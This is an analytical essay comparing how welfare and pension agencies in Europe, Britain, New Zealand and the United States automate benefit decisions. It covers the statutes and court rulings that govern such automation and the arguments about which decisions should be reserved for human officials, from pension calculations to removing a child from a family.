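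Much of the list is unsurprising and covers decisions such as child benefit, the maternity grant and student aid awarded exactly as requested. But the list also includes refusals and cancellations. The computer refuses social assistance, the benefit of last resort, if the applicant has not sent bank statements and nothing else prevents automated processing. It also cancels the aid of students who do not answer a request for information about their academic progress.

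Kela's *Automatiska beslut om avbrott i folkpensionen* (2024) describes a similar procedure for national pensions. Kela sends a review form to pensioners who live abroad, and to those in Finland whose national pension depends on a foreign one. If Kela does not receive the form in time, the computer suspends the pension, unless a rule written in advance sends the case to a person.

The word "indisputable" describes only the fact that the computer tests, so an agency can make almost any case indisputable by testing a narrow enough fact. Nobody can dispute that a pensioner's form is missing, for example, but the reason may be very disputable, since the pensioner could be in hospital or the letter could have gone to an old address. British officials have to consider hardship before they suspend Universal Credit, and that question has no indisputable answer.

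Kela generally has staff check a random sample of certain automated decisions. This is a reasonable way to address the problem the Swedish auditors found, because a random sample can include people who never complained.

Finland's earnings-related pensions come from separate insurers, which the law treats as authorities when they decide claims. Varma's *Automated decision-making* lists old-age pensions and partial old-age pensions among the decisions its computer makes, and each decision letter mentions the automation. Ilmarinen's *Automated decision-making* describes a similar system. For someone retiring from a job, the computer issues a provisional decision based on earnings up to the month the pension starts. It issues the final decision, which the pensioner can appeal, after the employer reports the last month's pay and the end of the employment to a national income register.

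Ilmarinen also automates decisions about the assumed income on which self-employed people pay contributions, which are much less like arithmetic. This income is the salary that someone equally skilled would reasonably get for doing their work, and the law requires an overall assessment of it. The Finnish Centre for Pensions, the central body for these pensions, calculates a recommended range from statistical data and past practice. If a self-employed person applies for a figure within the range, the computer confirms it. Otherwise, an official considers the case.

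This looks like a sensible compromise, since the entrepreneur proposes the figure and the range is used only to identify who needs a closer look, but it stretches the idea of a bound decision. The computer can decide only because someone has turned an overall assessment into an upper and a lower limit, partly with the kind of modelling that Kela excludes. Elo, another Finnish pension insurer, openly states the wider principle that it may automate decisions under rules that leave some room for interpretation, provided that typical cases are always decided the same way in settled practice.

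Norway's welfare agency, Nav, uses automated processing for some applications for retirement pensions, child benefit, child maintenance, unemployment benefit, parental benefit and care benefit. Its system checks whether the person already receives another benefit for the same period, has given complete information and meets the legal criteria. It then sets the period and writes the notice. Nav's public description gives no figures, so it does not show whether computers decide most Norwegian pension claims or only the simplest ones.

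### What sends a case to an official

The most common reason an automated case goes to a person is incomplete information. At Keva, which insures Finland's public-sector workers, staff investigate if the personal data are inadequate or the applicant disputes them. Once staff resolve the problem, the case can return to automated processing.

An official has to decide requests that depend on the applicant's reasons. Finnish old-age pensions can normally start no earlier than three months before the month of the application. Someone who asks for an earlier date must have a valid reason, so Ilmarinen and Keva both send these claims to a person.

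Agencies differ most in whether they automate refusals. Since 2014, the Finnish Centre for Pensions has automatically issued certificates showing that a person working abroad remains covered by Finnish social security, but an official makes every refusal. Nav automatically refuses some applications and passes others to a case worker. Kela also automates some refusals.

Reserving refusals for officials seems reasonable, because people who get what they asked for rarely need to discuss it. Ilmarinen does not even have to give reasons for granting a pension, since it is accepting the applicant's claim. But a pension can be granted and still be too small, and an official who sees only refusals will never see that case.

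Dubois and Peroni (2025) studied the 27 EU countries and Norway in *Digitalisation of social protection*, a report for Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. They found that agencies rarely automate the whole assessment of an application. Staff often have to validate the information or the result, especially for rejections, and they process the unusual cases. Housing and minimum-income benefits tend to be less digital than others, partly because local authorities often run them and have to check income and assets.

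Officials therefore tend to handle the cases of people in unusual circumstances, whether or not those cases need judgement. Dubois and Peroni give the example of non-standard employment. Families with ties abroad are another example, as in the Dutch child-benefit system. In Sweden, officials handle all family benefits that involve another European country. Försäkringskassan reports that these investigations often take more than a year because officials must coordinate with foreign agencies.

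Automation may free officials for such cases, as its defenders often argue, but Dubois and Peroni found hardly any documented evidence of how agencies had used the staff and money they saved. They also warn that estimates of savings may leave out some of the costs. In Sweden, an application for care allowance took 119 days on average in January 2026, against a target of 90, and about 25,500 periodic reviews of that allowance were waiting at the start of the year, even though Försäkringskassan had about 750 more employees at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. The queues would presumably be longer without automation, but a right to a human decision is worth less if applicants have to wait about four months for one.

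Claimants can also have a person review their case. Nav gives applicants the right to have a case worker assess their application, and at the Finnish insurers a person examines every appeal. These rights help people who suspect that something is wrong.

### Benefits paid without an application

Some agencies no longer require an application. Child benefit suits this best, because births are already in a public register and the amount usually does not depend on the parents' income. Most Swedish families receive it automatically. Dubois and Peroni found that automatic payment is common in Europe, although it typically leaves out families in certain unusual situations.

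Other countries automate part of the process but still require the claimant to act. In Portugal, the social security institution sends parents a proposal to award child benefit, which they must accept. In Germany, once a newborn has a tax number, the family benefits office sends the parents a letter with access to a largely completed form. Since 2021, French housing-benefit applications have come with income data already filled in. The applicant must check the figures and add anything missing, such as alimony or income from abroad.

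In Estonia, a pregnant woman with a standard employment contract receives an offer of maternity benefit before her due date, with the amount, the dates and the method of calculation, but a self-employed woman has to apply. In Slovenia, a computer can identify household members and look up their finances, but the law requires a social worker to evaluate, print, sign and send each application personally.

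Paying people without an application reaches those who do not know their rights or are ashamed to ask, but it also removes a useful check. Applicants who fill in a form see the facts that will determine their award, while people who are paid automatically may assume that the agency has the facts right. The Portuguese and French arrangements keep some of that check and still spare people most of the work.

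### Underpaid pensions in Britain

One of the largest known errors in British pensions arose in a system that relied heavily on officials. The National Audit Office reported in *Investigation into underpayment of State Pension* (2021) that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion. The average underpayment was about £8,900. Some of the errors dated back to 1985, and most of the people affected were women.

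These pensioners had reached pension age under the rules that applied before April 2016, when a person's pension could depend on the contributions of a husband or wife. A married woman with a small pension of her own could have it raised to about 60% of the full basic pension (£82.45 a week in 2021–22) once her husband claimed his. A woman still receiving £40 lost £42.45 a week, or more than £2,200 a year. Widows could inherit part of a husband's pension, and people over 80 could qualify for a minimum amount even if they had paid few contributions.

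From March 2008, DWP had to pay the married woman's increase without waiting for a claim. This often depended on one official setting a reminder on the wife's file and another acting on it when her husband retired or she turned 80. Officials often missed one of these steps. The auditors also blamed complicated rules, the need to check several computer systems, instructions that staff found hard to use and a lack of training for complex cases.

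DWP's quality checks concentrated on new claims and reported changes, so they tended to miss these cases, where the error was that nothing had happened on the file. DWP also had no good way of noticing that many separate complaints had the same cause. It recognised the scale of the problem only in 2020, after pensioners and journalists had asked questions, and then had to review about 400,000 cases. The estimate rose in 2022 to 237,000 people and £1.46 billion, but later reviews lowered it.

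Almost everything these women were owed was set by bound decisions, which depended on dates, a percentage and contribution records. A program that recalculated each pension on the right dates would probably have prevented many of the underpayments. But DWP also found that many mothers' contribution records lacked the protection they had earned while raising children, largely because child benefit forms did not require a National Insurance number until 2000. Even a program that worked correctly would have calculated the wrong pension from those records.

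The two audits cannot establish whether officials make more mistakes than computers, because the British auditors counted errors in a mostly manual system and the Swedish auditors reported no error rate for automated decisions. In both countries, though, waiting for appeals would have been a poor way to find the errors. A British pensioner whose letter gave too low an amount would have had to know the 60% rule and her husband's contribution record to notice.

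## Where laws let a machine decide and where they require a person

Kela leaves disputed cases to officials both out of caution and because a Finnish statute requires it. Other countries have very different statutes. Some limit automation according to whether a decision involves discretion, and others according to how seriously it affects the person. New Zealand's parliament recently let the welfare ministry automate any of its decisions, as long as the ministry follows a standard it writes itself.

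### Laws that depend on discretion

Germany has the plainest test. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an agency to issue a decision entirely by machine only if another legal provision permits it. The law must also leave the agency no choice about what to do (*Ermessen*) and no room for an assessment of its own that courts will not fully review (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

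The section is looser than a rule that machines may make only bound decisions, though it sounds like one. German courts fully review how agencies apply most vague terms, on the theory that each case has one right answer. They leave agencies a margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) only in a few areas, such as grading exams. Read literally, the section would let a program decide whether two people live together like a married couple, if another law permitted it.

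Pensions and most other German social benefits come under a different provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which does not mention discretion. An agency may automate a decision fully if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It must also take account of relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated procedure would otherwise miss. Many German lawyers regard discretion as one of the reasons for involving an official, so the two tests may usually lead to the same result. The test in section 31a is harder to program, though. If a widow explains in a free-text box why her income has changed, the system has to recognise that someone should read her explanation.

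Finland added chapter 8b to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023, after a parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax authority for automating decisions without a proper legal basis. An agency may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. A computer can therefore, for example, calculate and issue an award after an official has settled a disputed fact.

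The computer must follow rules that people have written in advance based on the applicable law, which in practice excludes models that learn from old cases. The agency has to tell people that it automated the decision. Unless the decision gave them everything they asked for, they must also be able to demand a free review, which the agency may not automate. Companion rules require the agency to document and test the system and formally approve it before use.

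The statute's weak point is that the agency itself judges in advance which matters need individual consideration. This allows Elo, the pension insurer, to automate decisions under rules that leave some room for interpretation. The statute doesn't limit how much an agency may decide in advance, although a court could still find that it had gone too far.

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 has no comparable condition and lists automation among the ways an agency can decide. Yet officials still decide every application for care allowance. This suggests that practical obstacles can restrain agencies about as much as a statute does, at least while programming a judgement remains expensive.

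### Laws that depend on the effect on the person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads it as a ban with three exceptions. A company may rely on the first two, which apply when the person explicitly consents or a contract requires the decision. A public agency will normally need the third, for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

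Granting or refusing a pension has legal effects, so Article 22 applies to every fully automated benefit decision. But the exception lets national parliaments decide when to allow such decisions, as Germany and Finland have done. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data or other sensitive information, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

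The court's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 made it harder for an agency to avoid the Article by having an official press a button at the end, so that the decision no longer seems "solely" automated. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been answerable under the Article, and the bank could not have explained how SCHUFA had reached the score.

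Two weeks later, Austria's highest administrative court applied the same reasoning to a program that scored jobseekers' chances of finding work. It sent the case back for findings on how far advisers relied on the score. The ruling therefore covers decision support as well as full automation, but its effect depends on how far advisers rely on a score. That is difficult to prove, because advisers who follow a score nine times out of ten may be deferring to it or may simply agree with it.

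Britain inherited Article 22's ban on significant decisions made solely by machine, but now allows them by default. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on these decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make them on most lawful grounds. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The ban still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, with exceptions much like the European ones. None of these rules apply to decisions with "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may issue regulations on what that means.

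The change is smaller than it looks for benefits, because section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* already allowed "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make any benefit decision that falls to the Secretary of State. The section makes no exception for decisions that require judgement, so the limit on automating those comes from general administrative law. An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argues that a system without enough human oversight may amount to an unlawful "fettering" of discretion, which means applying a fixed rule where Parliament wanted someone to consider the case. It could also be an unlawful delegation of authority. A claimant has to go to court to enforce either principle, whereas a German or Finnish agency has to apply its statutory test before it switches the system on.

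The EU's AI Act takes a third approach by regulating the AI system itself. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The developer must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias), and disregard, override or stop it. The agency must assign competent people to oversee the system and, before first using it, assess its effects on fundamental rights. EU institutions agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

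The Act will not apply to most of the systems that issue benefit decisions today, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only execute rules written by people. A pension calculator is therefore not covered, even if it issues millions of awards. The Act may still apply to a model that only suggests an answer to an official.

### Hearings and public employees in the United States

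American law has no general rule about automated benefit decisions. Its main protection comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a Supreme Court case that predates such decisions. In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after letting the family object in writing, and offered a hearing only afterwards. The Court held that the Constitution entitles recipients to a hearing before their payments stop. They must get notice of the reasons and be able to speak in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial person must then decide based on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons. The Court thought written objections were inadequate, partly because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case.

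*Goldberg* requires a person to hear the recipient's case before benefits stop, if the recipient asks. It does not prevent a computer from selecting the case or drafting the notice. A hearing beforehand is a stronger right than a later review, because the recipient can still pay the rent during the dispute. This right helps less when an application is refused, and not at all when a recipient doesn't understand that the notice requires a response.

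In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court declined to extend the same right to people receiving disability insurance, and allowed the government to stop their payments before holding a hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden of more procedure. Disability insurance is not based on financial need, and the court thought decisions that rested largely on doctors' written reports were less likely to depend on whether someone was believable. Americans therefore have a weaker right to an advance hearing in disability cases, which need a great deal of judgement. A statute partly compensates by requiring the Social Security Administration to make every reasonable effort to have a physician, psychologist or psychiatrist complete the medical part of the review.

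Some programmes also require public employees to decide who qualifies. For food assistance, states must use staff hired under merit rules, through open competition and without political favour. Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, has a similar restriction. In 1997 the federal government used such rules to stop Texas from handing eligibility decisions to private companies.

Congress wrote the merit rules to prevent patronage, so they are a poor guide to what a computer may do. Medicaid regulations require some automation. At renewal, a state must first check the data it already has and, if they are sufficient to confirm eligibility, renew coverage without contacting the person. But it must ask the person for information before ending coverage. Several Nordic agencies are also more willing to rely on databases to approve benefits than to deny them.

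### New Zealand's general power to automate

New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 has almost every element of the other laws, but it does not limit which decisions the ministry may automate. The government took it through all its stages under urgency, which skips the select committee and public submissions. It passed its third reading on 29 May, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions*. New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) records royal assent on 4 June. The power to automate took effect on 1 July. Under the bill, new rules for children who turn 18 took effect on 4 September and new rules for medical evidence on 30 November.

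New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) runs most benefits and the public pension. Section 363A of the Social Security Act used to list the matters that MSD could automate. The *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* deletes that list. MSD may now approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under any legislation it administers, and under assistance programmes that have no basis in legislation.

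In return, the bill requires MSD to have a standard covering seven topics, including accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight. MSD must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission about the standard but does not need their agreement. The topics match the headings of a version MSD had approved three weeks before the vote, so the legislation made the headings compulsory and left the contents to MSD.

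Social Development Minister Louise Upston described a much narrower plan in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). She said that the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) would automate decisions that "are straightforward and do not require discretion". Work and Income, the part of MSD that deals with claimants, repeats this in *Modernising our processes* (2026) and rules out generative AI.

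The standard, which the New Zealand Gazette published in May as *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), is less restrictive. Before MSD automates a discretionary decision, it must identify any legal risks. The "business owner", the official accountable for the process, may then mitigate, remove or accept them. The standard's definition of automation also includes patterns found by machine learning. The minister's promise therefore describes MSD's current intention, and a later minister could abandon it without going back to Parliament.

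MSD had already automated processes that contained discretionary decisions, according to its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025). The surrounding explanation is blacked out, mostly as legally privileged. Labour's Helen White complained in the debate that the redactions made the problem the bill was supposed to solve very hard to understand. A fair guess is that MSD doubted whether some of its existing automation was lawful and wanted Parliament to settle the matter.

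#### What the computer does, and when staff look first

MSD sets out the three processes in its *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026). The largest is the *mandatory review*, which checks at least once a year whether someone still qualifies. MSD shows people the information it holds about them and asks whether it is correct. If they confirm it, the computer continues the benefit at the same rate. If they do not reply in time, the computer suspends the benefit. If they report a change, a staff member examines the case.

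Medical reviews work similarly for people who are too ill or disabled to work. The computer processes a new medical certificate if it shows no change, and suspends the benefit if no certificate arrives. In the third process, the computer removes a child from the caregiver's benefit at 18 unless the caregiver has confirmed that the child is still studying and financially dependent. Removing the child may reduce or end the payment.

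One of the first uses under the new law was the automated review of the Orphan's Benefit and the Unsupported Child's Benefit, which go to people raising children whose parents cannot look after them. A second New Zealand Gazette notice of the same title, dated 1 July, announced these reviews. The computer may exempt a caregiver from the review, continue the benefit or suspend it.

The explanatory material says staff must look first in two situations that might otherwise pass as "no change": when a person gets only supplementary payments and declares no income, and when a person's declared income, housing costs or disability costs have stayed the same for three years. A human check is sensible in both, since a computer that compares this year's answer with last year's would find nothing wrong. But the clauses themselves don't mention staff. They place the duty on "MSD", which now has a general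 power to perform its duties by computer.

The bill makes suspension a bound decision. If a person misses the deadline in a mandatory review, MSD "must suspend" the payment, and for many benefits it must suspend most of the person's other payments too. It must cancel them if the person still has not complied after eight weeks, or after two years for certain pensions. MSD must give at least 20 working days' notice where practicable. It may extend the deadline for a good reason, by up to 20 working days for a mandatory review and generally up to 40 for medical evidence, but usually only for people who make contact before the deadline. The legislature has removed the question of hardship, which British officials have to consider, so the computer can apply the rule without any judgment.

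MSD had already run annual checks under a law passed in 2025. The Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* reports that a ministry review found MSD had wrongly suspended more than 30,000 payments. Of these, 16,720 were winter heating payments to pensioners and veterans, whom the law's drafters had forgotten to exempt. Staff and claimants complained for three months and were told that the system was working as the legislation intended, and it was indeed following the law as written.

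The other wrongful suspensions affected people who had confirmed their circumstances but whose papers staff had not checked in time. Of these people, 2,460 temporarily lost their main benefit. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) attributes these suspensions to a gap in the legislation and a backlog caused by underestimating the work. The payments depended on whether staff had processed a reply, as well as on the seemingly simple fact of whether someone had sent one.

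#### The arguments over the Act

The government's best argument for automation is scale. MSD estimated that granting winter heating payments by hand to more than 900,000 people would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. Those staff could instead help people find work or sort out complicated claims. Upston also expects automation to reduce errors and debt. People keep their right to a review, and under the standard a person must carry it out and be able to look beyond the automated step. If MSD cannot sufficiently reduce bias in a process, it must bring people back into it.

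Critics object most to the breadth of the power. The Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people’s survival* (2026) argues that a computer cannot weigh what a family needs this week or how a refusal would affect them. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) points out that MSD itself decides what counts as "straightforward". It describes a man who spent about a year trying to stop automated notices about work from reaching his wife, who has dementia. CCS wants MSD to leave decisions on disability payments to people until the Law Commission finishes reviewing automated government decisions and Parliament puts safeguards into law.

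A separate, earlier bill let MSD automate benefit sanctions. New Zealand's Law Society objected to automating those that require evaluative judgement, such as sanctions involving money management or community work (RNZ, 2025).

In a submission on the same sanctions bill, the Privacy Commissioner (2025) recommended a review of MSD's standard in connection with the expansion of automation. MSD reviewed it, and the Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards in the 2026 bill but remained concerned about the general power itself. The committee that advises New Zealand's government on the design of legislation also warned of the risks of such a broad provision. MSD replied that the safeguards were sufficient.

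Some of the criticism goes too far. CCS contrasts New Zealand with the EU, which classes AI that assesses welfare eligibility as high-risk. But CCS describes MSD's system as rules-based, and the EU's Act would probably not cover such a system. CCS also cites savings of $157.9 million over four years as evidence that the system will lean towards refusal. MSD gives roughly the same total, over five years, for a package that includes the 2025 law on annual checks. It attributes only about $20.5 million to the 2026 Act, all from the new process for 18-year-olds.

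However, the $20.5 million weakens the minister's claim that the law does not change eligibility. Caregivers previously did not have to confirm that an 18-year-old was still a dependent child. Now the payment for that child ends if they don't confirm it, even for some families who still qualify.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* reports a suggestion that the Act should have specified what MSD may and may not automate. This seems right, because if MSD really intends to automate only decisions that involve no discretion, a clause saying so would hardly have restricted it, and Germany and Finland already have such clauses.

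### Five decisions under five countries' laws

The table applies the wording of these laws to typical cases. Courts have tested few of these combinations, so some entries are the most likely reading rather than settled law.

| Decision | Germany | Finland | Britain | New Zealand | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an old-age pension | Computer may decide unless something calls for an official | Computer may decide a standard case | Computer may decide; human review on request | Computer may decide; human review on request | No general ban; hearing on request after a refusal |
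| Monthly means test | Computer may decide if the facts are clear | Computer may decide once a person has settled any disputed facts | Computer may decide; human review on request | Computer may decide; human review on request | Public employees determine food assistance; hearing on request before a cut |
| Suspension for not replying | Probably an official, because the agency has discretion | Computer may decide under rules set in advance | Computer may decide, but someone must be able to exercise the discretion | Computer suspends, because the law requires suspension | Notice first; in the main poverty programmes, a hearing on request before payment stops |
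| Disability assessment | Official | Official assesses; computer may issue the result | Automation needs a special legal basis because of the health data | Health practitioner certifies; the law allows a computer to decide | Doctor or psychologist normally completes the medical review |
| Removal of a child | Family court; youth office in an emergency | Administrative court if the family objects; otherwise an official | Court; police officer in an emergency (England and Wales) | Family Court, under a separate Act | Judge; officials or police in an emergency |

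The countries agree on the first and last rows. They differ most over suspension for not replying, which looks like the simplest decision to program. The German entry depends on a provision that an agency "may", after a written warning, withhold all or part of a benefit from someone who fails to cooperate, so the agency has to choose. New Zealand's law uses "must", which leads to the opposite result for the same unanswered letter. A legislature can therefore move a decision from officials to computers by changing one verb, even in a country whose automation law protects discretion.

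The requirements for human involvement in the disability row are weaker than they look. In New Zealand a practitioner has to certify the illness, but no provision requires a person at MSD to read the certificate. The British restriction could disappear if Parliament authorised automated assessments and a court accepted that they served a substantial public interest.

### Whether any law forbids automated removal

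The statutes in the table prevent a computer from removing a child from its parents by giving that power to a court. In England and Wales, only a court can make a care order under the Children Act 1989. German family courts must normally hear both the child and the parents in person. None of the statutes explicitly forbids a computer to make the decision, because their drafters had no reason to think of machines.

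Emergency powers work the same way. An English police officer may keep a child safe for up to 72 hours if the officer has "reasonable cause to believe" that the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm. A German youth office may take a child into its care at once, but if the parents object, it must return the child or go to the family court without delay.

Finland comes closer to having an automation rule that applies directly. If the parents, and a child aged 12 or over, accept the placement, an official decides without a court. Chapter 8b then applies, and it is hard to imagine a placement that requires no individual consideration.

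France comes closest to an express ban. Under its data protection law, no court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may rest on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. A children's judge who based a child's removal on a parent's risk score would probably break this rule. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also states that AI may support judges but that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", though a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own.

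International law is less explicit. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child allows a child to be separated from their parents against the parents' will only if "competent authorities subject to judicial review" find it necessary for the child. Everyone involved must have a chance to take part in the proceedings. The Convention does not require the authority to be a person, but it is hard to see how parents could take part if a machine simply calculated the decision.

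In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered a fixed rule, applied without a computer, for removing children from their parents. Illinois law treated unmarried fathers as unfit, so when Peter Stanley's partner died, the state took their children without assessing him as a father. The court held that he was entitled to a hearing on his fitness, and wrote that "procedure by presumption is always cheaper and easier than individualized determination." The objection applies equally to a program that removes children whenever a score passes a threshold, because it too would judge a parent by the features of a group.

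Relying on courts leaves the earlier stages of a case much less protected, since screening involves no hearing. The AI Act's high-risk list covers AI that assists judges but does not name child-protection screening, although a government might argue that some of this screening counts as an essential public service.

In Europe, the *SCHUFA* ruling may do more to fill this gap. If screening workers draw strongly on a risk score and an investigation significantly affects a family, the score itself could count as an automated decision that requires a legal basis and safeguards. The case concerned a company that sold scores to a bank, so an agency that scores families for its own staff might argue that the ruling doesn't cover it. Families in the United States and New Zealand, where researchers did much of the early work on such scores, have no equivalent argument.

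## The arguments for reserving decisions to people, and the replies

Most laws that require a person to decide do not explain why. Philosophers and legal scholars have offered several reasons, each of which would reserve a different set of decisions for people. The two extremes, calculating a pension and removing a child, are useful for testing these reasons. An argument that would forbid a computer to calculate pensions probably goes too far, and a good argument should help explain why a computer should not remove a child.

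To decide whether to remove a child from their family, someone has to predict whether the child will come to harm, find out whether harm has already happened, and judge what would be best for the child. An argument may apply strongly to one of these questions and weakly to another.

### Judging each case on its own merits

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) examines *individual justice*, the idea that someone should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. A written rule fixes what matters before the case arises, and a statistical model treats a new case like the old ones it resembles. Either may miss an unforeseen fact that should change the result. Binns concludes that only human judgment can provide individual justice.

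Other scholars think the problem is the data. Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that law has traditionally earned its credibility by carefully evaluating each person, whereas a predictive algorithm draws its authority from knowledge about populations. According to Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, turning a life into data loses essential detail because a database records what people did but not why. A file may show that a mother missed three appointments but not that her bus route had closed.

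None of this justifies reserving pension calculations for officials. The American formula ignores why someone has a gap in earnings, so an official who considered the reason would be breaking the rule. In a child removal case, by contrast, the law requires the court to consider the particular child and family.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, replies that good judgment often relies on generalisation. An experienced social worker, for example, recognises a warning sign because they have seen it in other families. Huq adds that a machine can use information about the individual, and that people often rely on statistics. This reply has become stronger since 2020 because the models Huq discussed mostly scored a fixed set of variables, while language models can read letters, interview notes and medical reports, including a mother's explanation about her bus.

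The argument must therefore rest on something other than missing information, most plausibly the need for someone who is free to decide that the usual pattern should not apply. As Binns acknowledges, that freedom can conflict with consistency and equal treatment. If people review only some cases, only some claimants get individual justice. Dutch child benefit already had this problem, because whether an official looked at a family's application depended partly on whether the case had a foreign element.

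### Being heard and getting reasons

The person affected by a decision may know something that is not in the file. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake emerged only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

Pensions need this protection too, since the earnings record may be wrong. But a person only has to correct the record, and then the computer can recalculate the pension. In a child removal case, almost everything depends on facts that the parents may dispute.

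Huq thinks Taylor's story is a poor guide to policy because policy should be judged by how many mistakes the whole system makes. Some people who appeal will be like Taylor, but others, whom Huq calls "Elizabeth Taylors", can tell a good story even though the computer rightly refused them. An official cannot reliably tell them apart and may overturn correct decisions along with wrong ones. Wealth and education may also determine who appeals. Huq would rather spend the time that appeals take on testing and repairing the system. Where the law lists a fixed set of relevant facts, a claimant's new reasons usually cannot change the result.

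That last point does not answer Taylor, who complained that the check had got a relevant fact wrong. The advice to test the system is sounder, as the British pension underpayments showed, but an agency can test its system and still listen to people who object. For pensions, an occasional objection that succeeds when it shouldn't also does little harm, because nobody else loses a pension as a result, whereas a housing scheme with a waiting list may have to turn someone away.

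Some people value a hearing even if it changes nothing. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan holds that citizens owe the law allegiance only if it treats them as morally responsible equals. Huq admits to having no complete answer, but doubts that a human decision-maker necessarily shows more respect. An official may rank a claimant within minutes, dislike them for bad reasons, or make them describe their failings to a powerful stranger. People on welfare already suffer from stigma, and some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. This reply is persuasive when someone is filling in a benefit form, but much less so when parents are about to lose a child and may badly want to tell someone why that would be wrong.

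A hearing also achieves little if the decision comes without reasons. In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2021) distinguish a legal explanation, which connects the facts to the law, from a causal one, which describes the inner workings that produced the result. If a Danish municipality refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost while caring for a sick child, for example, it has to explain why the illness does not count as serious under the statute. It is not expected to describe the activity in the caseworker's brain, and Olsen and colleagues see no need for it to reveal a model's weights either. They want the same standard for people and machines, and propose an "administrative Turing test", under which an agency could use algorithmic decisions only if a person could not immediately tell them from human ones.

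A text may pass the test because it is plausible, even if it doesn't explain the decision. Language models can now write a convincing justification for almost any result, but Danish law also requires the stated reasons to be the actual grounds for the decision. Officials rationalise too, though a lawyer can question them about it. The problem hardly arises for pensions, because a rule-based program can print every step of its calculation, which few officials could do from memory.

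### Being judged by someone who could be in your place

Many defences of human judgment assume that people catch errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect that defence to weaken as machines improve, so they look for one that does not depend on accuracy. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be subject to such decisions themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be on trial too, and that possibility ought to affect how the juror judges. They think the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

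Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect this with mercy in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. In their view, someone who could have been in the other person's place can show mercy, which is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

A pension formula passes this test even if no official applies it, because most of the legislators who vote for it and the programmers who code it will live under similar rules when they grow old. Removing a child from a family is different, because a judge may be a parent and could face the same decision, while a computer could not.

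Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is valuable for the purposes it serves, and that a system with AI judges might serve those purposes in another way. For example, if role reversal is meant to stop one group from judging another more harshly than itself, a well-tested program that belongs to no group might do better. Role reversal is also imperfect among human judges. Few family judges are poor, while child-protection agencies investigate poor families far more often than rich ones, so these judges may have little real chance of being judged in such a case themselves.

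Huq objects to the appeal to mercy on the grounds that mercy is a gift, so nobody can have a right to it. Leniency towards the parents may also harm the child, whom a care order is meant to protect. Still, the idea of role reversal explains why people might object to a machine that they knew to be right, which concerns about accuracy cannot explain.

### Someone who answers for the decision

People harmed by a decision usually want to know who made it. Olsen and colleagues describe the fear that even when an official signs a decision, the official may defer so completely to the machine that nobody is really accountable. They reply that the agency stays fully responsible for all its decisions, however it makes them, and must be able to answer questions about them in ordinary language.

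Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, suggest that automation can improve accountability. A machine-learning system needs a goal stated with mathematical precision, while an official may follow aims that nobody has written down. But this helps the public only if the agency publishes the goal and someone has the power to change it.

For pensions, an official's name on each letter matters less than having someone in charge of the whole system, with a duty to find and explain its errors. Such a person would have been more useful to the British women whose pensions were underpaid.

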